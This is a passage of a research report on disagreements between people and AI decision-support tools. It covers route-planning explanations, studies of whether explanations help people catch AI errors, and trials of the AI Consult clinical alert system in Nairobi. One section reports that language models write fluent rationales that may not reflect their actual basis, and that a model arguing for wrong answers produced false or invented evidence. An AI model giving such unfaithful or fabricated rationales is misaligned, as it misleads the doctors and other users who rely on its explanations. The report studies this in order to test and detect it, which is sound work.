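If every flag proves correct, that suggests slightly less certain flags would also be worth raising. How low the share of correct flags can acceptably fall depends on the harms weighed in the flagging rule. A 9% share may be good for cancers but would be far too low for harmless cysts.

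A low acceptance rate can mean that the flags are poor or that the user is rejecting good ones. Only outcomes can show which. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms with high AI scores that both radiologists had called normal, and counted a woman as free of cancer only after two further negative screening rounds. A hospital could follow up its rejected flags in the same way, although it would take years.

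People may also avoid the software, which won't show up in a count of dismissed flags. In PRAIM's control group, 3,140 examinations scored high enough to trigger an alert, but nobody saw the alerts because radiologists read those examinations in other software. They had practical reasons for switching, such as a missing zoom function and difficulty showing their marks to colleagues who used other software, so they weren't necessarily reacting to too many alerts. But the effect was the same as setting the threshold too high, and a hospital would notice it only by recording which cases people read elsewhere.

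When the software doesn't flag a disagreement, there is no response from the doctor to measure. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random sample of cases a full human review, regardless of what the selection rule would have chosen. For a hospital, that sample should include disagreements the software did not flag and cases where the doctor and the AI agreed.

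## Explaining the AI's route in terms the person uses

A flag shows a person that the AI disagrees with her, but not why. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher wants to send a crew to hospital over the bridge, and a route-planning AI recommends the ring road. The AI might explain that the ring road is clear and takes 11 minutes. This may be true, but it doesn't address her reason for choosing the bridge, which is that she believes it takes eight. A useful explanation has to start from the point where her reasoning and the AI's first differ.

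### Facts, inferences, weights and goals

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that the response to a disagreement should depend on its type. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. The dispatcher and the AI could differ at four points.

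| Where they differ | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether there are roadworks on the bridge | Check |
| An inference | Whether roadworks on the bridge will also slow the ring road | Test the step against records of past roadworks |
| A weight | How much a driver's report should count against the traffic feed | Compare how often each has been right |
| A goal | Whether a patient with a spinal injury needs the quickest journey or the smoothest | Leave it to the people responsible for the patient |

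If the dispatcher wants a smooth journey, more accurate travel times won't change her mind, nor should they. In the bone lesion case from the start of this report, the radiologist and the system give different weight to the same evidence. They could agree on the patient's age and on how the margins look, and still reach different diagnoses. Checking the age again wouldn't settle the disagreement, but figures on how often lesions with such margins turn out to be metastases in patients of that age might.

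Sometimes the person and the AI use a word differently. An AI might count an ambulance journey as finished at the hospital gate, while the dispatcher counts it as finished when the crew hands over the patient. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) treat definitions as a separate source of disagreement, alongside current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. They argue that differences over definitions need translation, while research and critical tests can narrow differences over causes. They have no separate category for weights, which matter more in diagnosis than in the public debates they studied.

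### Finding the root divergence

People who disagree about an answer usually disagree about several things on the way to it, and some of those differences are only consequences of others. Koçak and colleagues call a divergence a root if it doesn't depend on any other, and derivative if it would disappear once its root was resolved. Their method, adapted to a person and an AI, has five steps:

1. Write out each side's reasoning as a chain of premises leading to the answer, including premises that neither side stated but the argument needs.
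2. Check that the answers conflict. If one person could consistently hold both, there is nothing to settle.
3. Find the claims about the same point that can't both be true, and narrow each one down to the most specific premise that carries the conflict.
4. For each conflict, ask whether it would dissolve if another were settled. If it would, set it aside as derivative.
5. Decide what type of difference each remaining conflict is, and respond accordingly.

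The dispatcher and the AI disagree about whether there are roadworks on the bridge, how long it takes to cross, and whether a crew using it would arrive in time. If they settle whether there are roadworks, the other two disagreements go away. But if they also disagree about whether a street market is blocking the High Street, that is a second root disagreement, because no fact about the bridge would settle it.

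Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to apply the method to interviews about the risks of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered catastrophic risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considered it impossible to control superintelligent AI permanently. The models identified seven disagreements between the two men, with three roots. One root was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the disagreements would disappear if the men agreed on that.

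Another example shows why the type of disagreement matters. Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest her measurements, but he disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. Better measurements of loneliness would therefore not bring them closer to agreement.

People are most likely to skip the step of writing down unstated premises. In 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one. Speakers left only about 9% of factual premises unstated, but 39.7% of definitions and 42.5% of value judgements. If doctors' notes follow the same pattern, software that compares only the written reasons will find differences over facts but miss differences over goals. Asking the doctor what she is trying to achieve or avoid would reveal some of the missed differences.

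Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains, and neither had any reservations about 196. That is reassuring about the extraction, but the check didn't test whether the models correctly separated roots from consequences. The speakers were also defending public positions, often without having met. In a hospital, the doctor is present and can say which difference matters to her.

### Answering "why this rather than mine?"

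A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI chose its answer rather than the person's. The software needs the person's answer to produce this explanation, which is another reason to record that answer beforehand.

For planning problems, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a contrastive question as a constraint that the person adds to the problem. When the dispatcher asks "Why not the bridge?", the planner solves the problem again, this time requiring the ambulance to cross the bridge. In the planner's data the bridge takes 15 minutes, so her route is four minutes slower than the ring road. She can now see that the AI's estimate for the bridge is nearly twice her own.

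Similarly, a system that diagnosed a metastasis could report which findings would have to change for it to diagnose a cyst instead. If a younger age alone would change the diagnosis, the radiologist knows that the disagreement is about how much weight to give the patient's age.

A contrastive answer deals with only one alternative. After the dispatcher learns about the roadworks, she may ask about the High Street and then the tunnel. She could keep asking about one alternative at a time, but software with a model of how she pictures the whole task could work out in advance what she needs to be told.

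### The smallest change to the person's picture

Model reconciliation explains an AI's plan by correcting the person's model of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a plan can be the best one in the AI's model and look like a mistake in the person's. The AI could instead choose a plan the person expects, which is the conformance discussed earlier, but that may mean giving up the better plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the AI's plan optimal in that model as well.

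Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. If π is the AI's plan and M′ is the person's model after the explanation, the explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

Among all the complete explanations, the algorithm searches for the one that changes the person's model least. Suppose the dispatcher and the AI have these travel times for four routes, in minutes:

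| | Bridge | High Street | Ring road | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 8 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| AI | 15 | 14 | 11 | 12 |

They differ on all four. The AI could give her the whole list, but with a realistic road network the list would be far too long to read in an emergency. The algorithm looks for the shortest part of it that will do:

1. Start with her model and check whether the AI's route is already the best. It isn't, because the bridge takes eight minutes and the ring road 13.
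2. Correct one travel time at a time, always to the AI's figure, and check again after each correction.
3. If no single correction is enough, try pairs, then sets of three, and so on.
4. Stop at the first set that makes the AI's route the best, and present that set as the explanation.

| Corrections to her model | Bridge | High Street | Ring road | Tunnel | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 13 | 20 | Bridge |
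| Bridge | 15 | 10 | 13 | 20 | High Street |
| High Street | 8 | 14 | 13 | 20 | Bridge |
| Ring road | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 | Bridge |
| Tunnel | 8 | 10 | 13 | 12 | Bridge |
| Bridge and High Street | 15 | 14 | 13 | 20 | Ring road |

None of the other five pairs works, so the explanation is that roadworks have slowed the bridge to 15 minutes and the market has slowed the High Street to 14. The dispatcher doesn't need to hear about the tunnel or that the ring road is faster than she thought.

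The algorithm saves time by first trying corrections about the AI's route or the route that currently looks best. Once it has corrected the bridge, the High Street looks best, so it tries correcting the High Street before the tunnel.

A short explanation can fail when the person learns more. If a colleague then tells the dispatcher that the tunnel takes only 12 minutes, she will prefer it to the ring road, which she still believes takes 13. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that still holds whatever else the person learns about the remaining differences. Here, that explanation would also include the ring road's true time of 11 minutes. The stricter explanation is longer, but it would suit a dispatcher who will use the route all day.

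How much explanation the method saves depends on the task. In tests where the person's model differed from the planner's in ten places, explaining a plan took two or three corrections for block-stacking problems and one or two for a planetary rover. In delivery problems with five differences, it took four or all five. The search can also be slow. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten.

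The method's assumption that the software knows what the person believes matters more than its speed. Chakraborti and colleagues gave the algorithm the person's model in the same format as the AI's, but they acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it. A dispatcher could enter her four travel times in a few seconds, but a doctor could not write down everything she believes about a patient. The method also assumes that the person can work out the best plan once she has the right information, which is easy with four routes but much harder with a course of treatment.

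There may also be more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently. If either of two facts would be enough, the software should probably offer the one the person can check, such as roadworks visible on a traffic camera.

Model reconciliation moves the person towards the AI's model, whether or not that model is right. If the dispatcher has heard from a crew that the roadworks finished an hour ago, this form of explanation is still useful, because it names the fact the recommendation depends on and she can correct it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person accept or dispute the change.

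### When the person has no word for it

So far the dispatcher and the AI have used the same terms, such as bridges and minutes. But a neural network may respond to a pattern that nobody has named, in which case there is no existing term to use in the explanation.

One solution is to translate the pattern into terms the person already uses. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) describes methods for answering contrastive questions in terms that the user supplies, even if the AI represents the task in a form people can't read. A dispatcher might supply the term "school run", with examples of mornings when it applied and mornings when it didn't. If the network's pattern matched those examples closely, the software could explain that it avoided a road because of the school run. People have to collect the terms and examples and decide how close the match must be. A loose match would give the dispatcher an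 explanation that was understandable but wrong.

If no existing term fits, the person can try to learn the AI's concept from examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They looked for simple patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that went with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each one well.

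Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these positions, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

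In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have attacked with the bishop, to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The extra moves look pointless until much later, when the pushed pawn leaves the king exposed. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and in two of four new ones afterwards.

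This result is encouraging, but the study was very small. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. On another concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the teaching but missed one afterwards. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they were more used to their own strategies.

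This kind of teaching could be useful in medicine. If the unfamiliar detail that the breast-screening networks used was a new marker of disease, radiologists would have no name for it and would have to learn it from examples. But someone would first have to establish that the marker was real, or radiologists might learn to make a new mistake. Schut and colleagues point out that establishing this is harder in medicine than in chess.

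### Whether explanations help people tell who is right

An explanation is useful in a disagreement if it makes people more willing to accept the AI's answer, and does so more when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Under the flagging rule, this means raising the chance of a good switch more than the chance of a bad one. Four recent experiments measured something close to this, and explanations did not meet this standard in most of the conditions tested.

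Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates, each time answering before they saw the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw its reasoning, either in brief or at length.

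| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important rating. They also gained less from having that rating themselves. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

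"Crowds out" is a strong term for this result, because even the people who saw the extensive reasoning gained 15 points from what only they knew. Part of the shortfall may also arise because showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half of the experiment, and the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves. The increase in agreement during the second half is clearer evidence of a problem. The AI's reasoning covered only education and experience, so it gave people no reason to trust the recommendation over what they knew about personality.

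In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared visual puzzles with logic questions. In the visual puzzles, the solver works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing shape. Twenty-seven people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

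In a further experiment with 100 people, the researchers chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time. The AI's answer again helped people a great deal, but showing explanations or other information alongside it did not significantly improve their results further. People who read explanations by a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option. With 20 people in each group, the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

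The logic questions came from the American law school admission test, and the AI was again right on 60% of them. Eighty people took part, 20 in each group.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
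| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and the pair did better than the AI alone. People still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The experiment can't fully establish complementarity because it had no group without AI.

A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and notice which step is wrong. A verbal account of a grid of shapes is harder to check, because the reader has to translate every sentence back into the picture.

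Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, found a similar split when they changed only the layout of the AI's reasoning. Their system draws an argument as a graph, with premises and conclusions in boxes, linked by lines that show which claims support or oppose which. They compared this with ordinary text containing the same reasoning. For each of 15 questions, 204 people gave an initial answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer on five of the questions.

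On verbal puzzles, people who saw the graph followed wrong reasoning 14.4 percentage points less often than those who read text, and reached the right answer despite it 12.7 points more often. Nearly all of this benefit came from the hard questions. On visual puzzles, the graph made people 23.3 points worse at correcting mistakes and more likely to reject correct reasoning. A graph of a logical argument has the same structure as the problem, but a graph of claims about shapes is one more thing to interpret besides the picture.

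People were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it did harm. A hospital that chooses a display by asking doctors which one they prefer could therefore choose the less helpful one.

### Showing disagreement inside the AI's advice

An AI's advice often combines several sources, and it seems sensible to show people when those sources conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined advice, half the participants also saw the two separate assessments, and half received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time,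 whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs and specifications disagree** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| **Photographs and specifications agree** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |

Both assessments came from the same model, so they were not independent. Showing people that the assessments disagreed changed almost nothing, but showing that they agreed made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. Agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

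The result suggests that displaying a disagreement is not enough. Each written explanation covered only its own source, so participants did not learn why the photographs and the specifications conflicted. A contrastive explanation might have shown them, for example, that the car looked well kept but had an unusually high mileage for its price. The result does not show that people always ignore conflict, because the researchers had deliberately made disagreement uninformative and gave participants no feedback to learn what it meant.

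The explanations raised accuracy slightly. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often led to more correct decisions. Even with both explanations and separate assessments, people were right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

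These experiments support giving people explanations they can check against the case in front of them, but offer little support for explanations that only describe the AI's reasoning. None of the four tested an explanation focused on the point where the person and the AI differed. Contrastive explanation and model reconciliation are promising because they direct attention to that point. To test whether they help people tell who is right, an experiment would need to include wrong answers from the AI and count how often people catch them.

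### Why a fluent rationale may not be the AI's actual basis

A route planner that uses model reconciliation chooses and explains its route with the same travel times. Anyone can correct the time for the bridge and run the planner again to see whether the route changes. A language model has no such list and generates its rationale as text. Mirsky and colleagues warn that such rationales can leave out factors that affected the answer, and that a fluent rationale may still make people more willing to accept the answer.

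A model can easily argue for an answer it did not reach. In preparing the graph experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write rationales for 60 wrong answers that they had picked at random. Two people who examined the rationales found false or invented evidence in 43% and faulty conclusions in 50%. These faults were almost entirely absent when the model argued for the right answer, so a careful reader could find signs that an answer was wrong.

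The reasoning that people see may also have been edited. For the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues shortened and tidied the model's original reasoning before showing it, because commercial chatbots do much the same. The original may itself be incomplete, so a doctor who searches such a summary for the root divergence may find one that had nothing to do with the AI's answer.

A hospital can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing it. Suppose the model diagnoses a metastasis and gives the patient's age, 47, as a reason. Staff can submit the same images and notes in a new conversation with the age changed to 15, and repeat both versions several times because the model's answers vary. If the model diagnoses a metastasis just as often, the age probably had little effect. If the diagnosis changes, the age mattered, although other things the model didn't mention may have mattered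 too. The earlier test, which swapped the images given to medical models, used the same principle.

Nobody has time to check whether the model's rationale is faithful for every patient, but a doctor can use a rationale without knowing that. If it mentions a fracture line through the lesion, she can look for the line on the scan. If the line is there, it is evidence about this patient, however the model arrived at its answer, but much weaker evidence about how the model will behave with the next patient.

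## Getting the person to reconsider

Even a good explanation has no effect if the person never goes back to the case. A reassessment is her second look at the case after a flag, whether or not she changes her answer. Software can make that second look optional, require it, or guide it with a question or an objection. A prompt that only adds pressure will probably make her correct more of her mistakes but also abandon more of her right answers.

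### Five ways to prompt a second look

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case from a clinic in Nairobi. A patient's blood test showed a low haemoglobin level and very small red blood cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. A decision-support system called AI Consult alerted the clinician to the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. The table gives invented examples of how five kinds of prompt might handle this case.

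| Prompt | In this case | What she has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional notice | A bell appears next to the diagnosis | Decide whether to open it | She never opens it |
| Notice she must acknowledge | A pop-up about anaemia blocks the next step | Read it and close it | She closes it without reading |
| Question | "Does your diagnosis explain every abnormal result?" | Go through the case again | She answers "yes" out of habit |
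| Request for evidence against her answer | "Name a result that tonsillitis doesn't explain." | Look for signs that she is wrong | She gives a token reason, or talks herself out of a right answer |
| Critique of her plan | "The plan leaves the low haemoglobin untreated." | Judge a specific objection | She becomes defensive, or accepts an objection that is wrong |

A system can combine these. AI Consult's most serious alerts, for example, are critiques that the clinician has to acknowledge.

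A question from the AI can't mislead the clinician about the patient, because it contains no claim about them. But it also gives her no new information, so it helps only if she can find the mistake herself. A critique identifies the problem for her, but it also passes on any error in the AI's reasoning.

Critiques have the longest history in computing. In the critiquing systems of the 1980s and 1990s, the user proposed a plan and the software commented on it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) traces today's design assistants back to early "critic" programs by Fischer, which pointed out where a designer's reasoning failed. The paper criticizes most recent prompts for asking users to think harder without presenting an opposing position, and proposes AI agents that argue with novice designers.

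Questions and requests for contrary evidence are closer to cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. In the version that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, people had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's. Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

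Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier research that forcing works more reliably than explanations for one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people follow automated advice more readily, and warns of alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

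Most of this research is about how to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answer. Berger and colleagues found that after a flag, people often make the opposite mistake and keep their own wrong answer. Asking a person why the AI might be wrong could make that worse by giving her more reasons to keep her answer. Asking for evidence against her own answer makes her more likely to switch, so she could give up correct answers more often. It is fairer to ask for the strongest evidence against each answer.

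### How AI Consult raises a problem

AI Consult provides the most detailed evidence on prompts in daily use. Penda Health, which developed it, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship, see most of the patients, often with no specialist to consult.

The first version, introduced in February 2024, was optional. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a button that sent the patient's record to a language model and let clinicians choose among four kinds of feedback. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

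The clinicians were sometimes right to ignore the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The clinicians had changed nothing in 62% of them. The advice almost always followed local guidelines, but the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none. If 7.8% of those cases had contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

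In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs during every visit, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

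| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must view and acknowledge before continuing |

After a red alert, she can change or keep her decision. If she changes it, the software checks the record again.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Checking earlier avoided this, but the software sometimes checked incomplete entries. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert about one field while still typing in another, the software treated her click as a sign that she had finished typing. This could set off one pop-up after another until the engineers changed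 the trigger.

The developers set the thresholds by giving the model definitions and examples of each colour. They made missing vital signs a red alert because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis properly without them. Alerts about gaps in the patient's history were also reasonable, but there were so many that acting on them all would have changed the clinics' working practices too much. Penda therefore relaxed that threshold. It also added the green tick after noticing that clinicians who saw nothing were waiting in case an alert appeared.

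The optional yellow notices can matter too. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow notice suggesting that she check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri could check his heart herself, so she didn't have to trust the AI's judgement. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

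In AI Consult, GPT-4o reads the clinician's diagnosis along with the rest of the record, so its judgement isn't independent. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, the same model often repeated clinicians' errors when it saw their answers. That may be one reason why physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where AI Consult's final colour for the diagnosis was green. The rate was higher for yellow (35.3%) and red (46.2%), so the colours were informative, but green didn't reliably mean that the diagnosis was right.

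### Fewer errors, after coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other clinicians' records but didn't show them the results. The study covered 39,849 visits, although the numbers given for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

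The main results come from March and April, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the system. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Based on the published figures, the rates work out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 49% instead of 57%.

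At first, requiring clinicians to acknowledge the red alerts was not enough to make them act, and many carried on regardless. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, although only one group had seen the alerts.

Penda then began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues coached clinicians and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it compared with her peers', and praised those who used the system well. They also encouraged clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since some had been sending patients for medicines before recording the prescription. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

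Korom and colleagues attribute much of the fall in errors to active deployment. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors, and the interval around that figure included zero. But Penda was also repairing the software during that month. Heavy use had slowed the responses, and red alerts weren't reliably visible. One infant with low oxygen levels died after the system had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Some of the later improvement probably came from alerts that arrived on time, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching.

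Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out.

Another possibility is that the clinicians learned to write notes that satisfied the software. Their notes became longer, and the physicians rated each visit from its written record, so better notes could look like better care. Ratings by GPT-4.1 and o3 showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had adapted to being checked by a language model. Still, the physicians also found fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate medicines, which longer notes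 alone would not easily explain.

The extra checking lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 minutes with it. Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the system used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial ran from 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, to 16 July.

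The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The odds ratio for failure between the two groups, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

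The adjusted odds ratio is below 1, which favours AI Consult, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher among patients in the AI Consult group. This can happen if more of those patients attended clinics where failures were common, and some clinics did contribute very different numbers to the two groups. One had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. The trial doesn't show a benefit to patients, because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment and the interval includes 1. It doesn't rule out a benefit either, since the interval extends to a 45% reduction in the odds of failure.

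Family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. However, there was no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

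| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **What the clinician did** | |
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |
| **Her decision to follow it or not** | |
| Justified | 28.4% |
| Not justified | 71.6% |

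The 28.4% is the share of the clinicians' decisions on all 1,000 alerts, including those they followed, that the physicians considered justified. It is not the share of alerts or rejections that were justified. Even if every fully followed alert was among the unjustified decisions, the physicians must have considered at least 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified. Clinicians were therefore ignoring much good advice, at least in part.

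Some clinicians may have had reasons that didn't appear in the record. An alert often recommends several things. The anaemia alert, for example, suggested reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for causes, ordering further tests and changing the treatment plan. A clinician who did only the most important of these would have followed the advice partly. In the earlier study, clinicians also complained of recommendations for drugs that weren't available locally, and of red alerts about injections for patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down. If each alert recommended only one action, it would be easier to tell a sensible compromise from neglect.

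### Why the two studies can differ

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Errors in visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Rate without AI Consult | About 35% for diagnosis, 57% for treatment | 2.0% |
| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching, personal figures and praise | No additional incentives |
| Main result | 16% and 13% fewer errors | No significant difference |

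The results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found better records and neither found a significant difference in how patients fared. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult said at a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

Treatment failure was rare, so even a worthwhile reduction would have been hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so some errors that physicians find in the records never lead to treatment failure.

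Clinicians may also have paid less attention to the alerts in the trial, which added no incentives or enforcement, than in the 2025 study. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, while clinicians in the 2025 study spent over three minutes longer on visits with AI Consult. The two studies may have measured time differently, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The trial's control group may have benefited from AI Consult too. Both studies took place in the same clinics, and clinicians with the system had just spent weeks learning to avoid red alerts. If some of them then joined the control group and kept their new habits, the difference between the groups would shrink. Agweyu and colleagues don't report how many did, but they warn that clinicians at the same clinic could have exchanged ideas during the trial, which would also shrink the difference.

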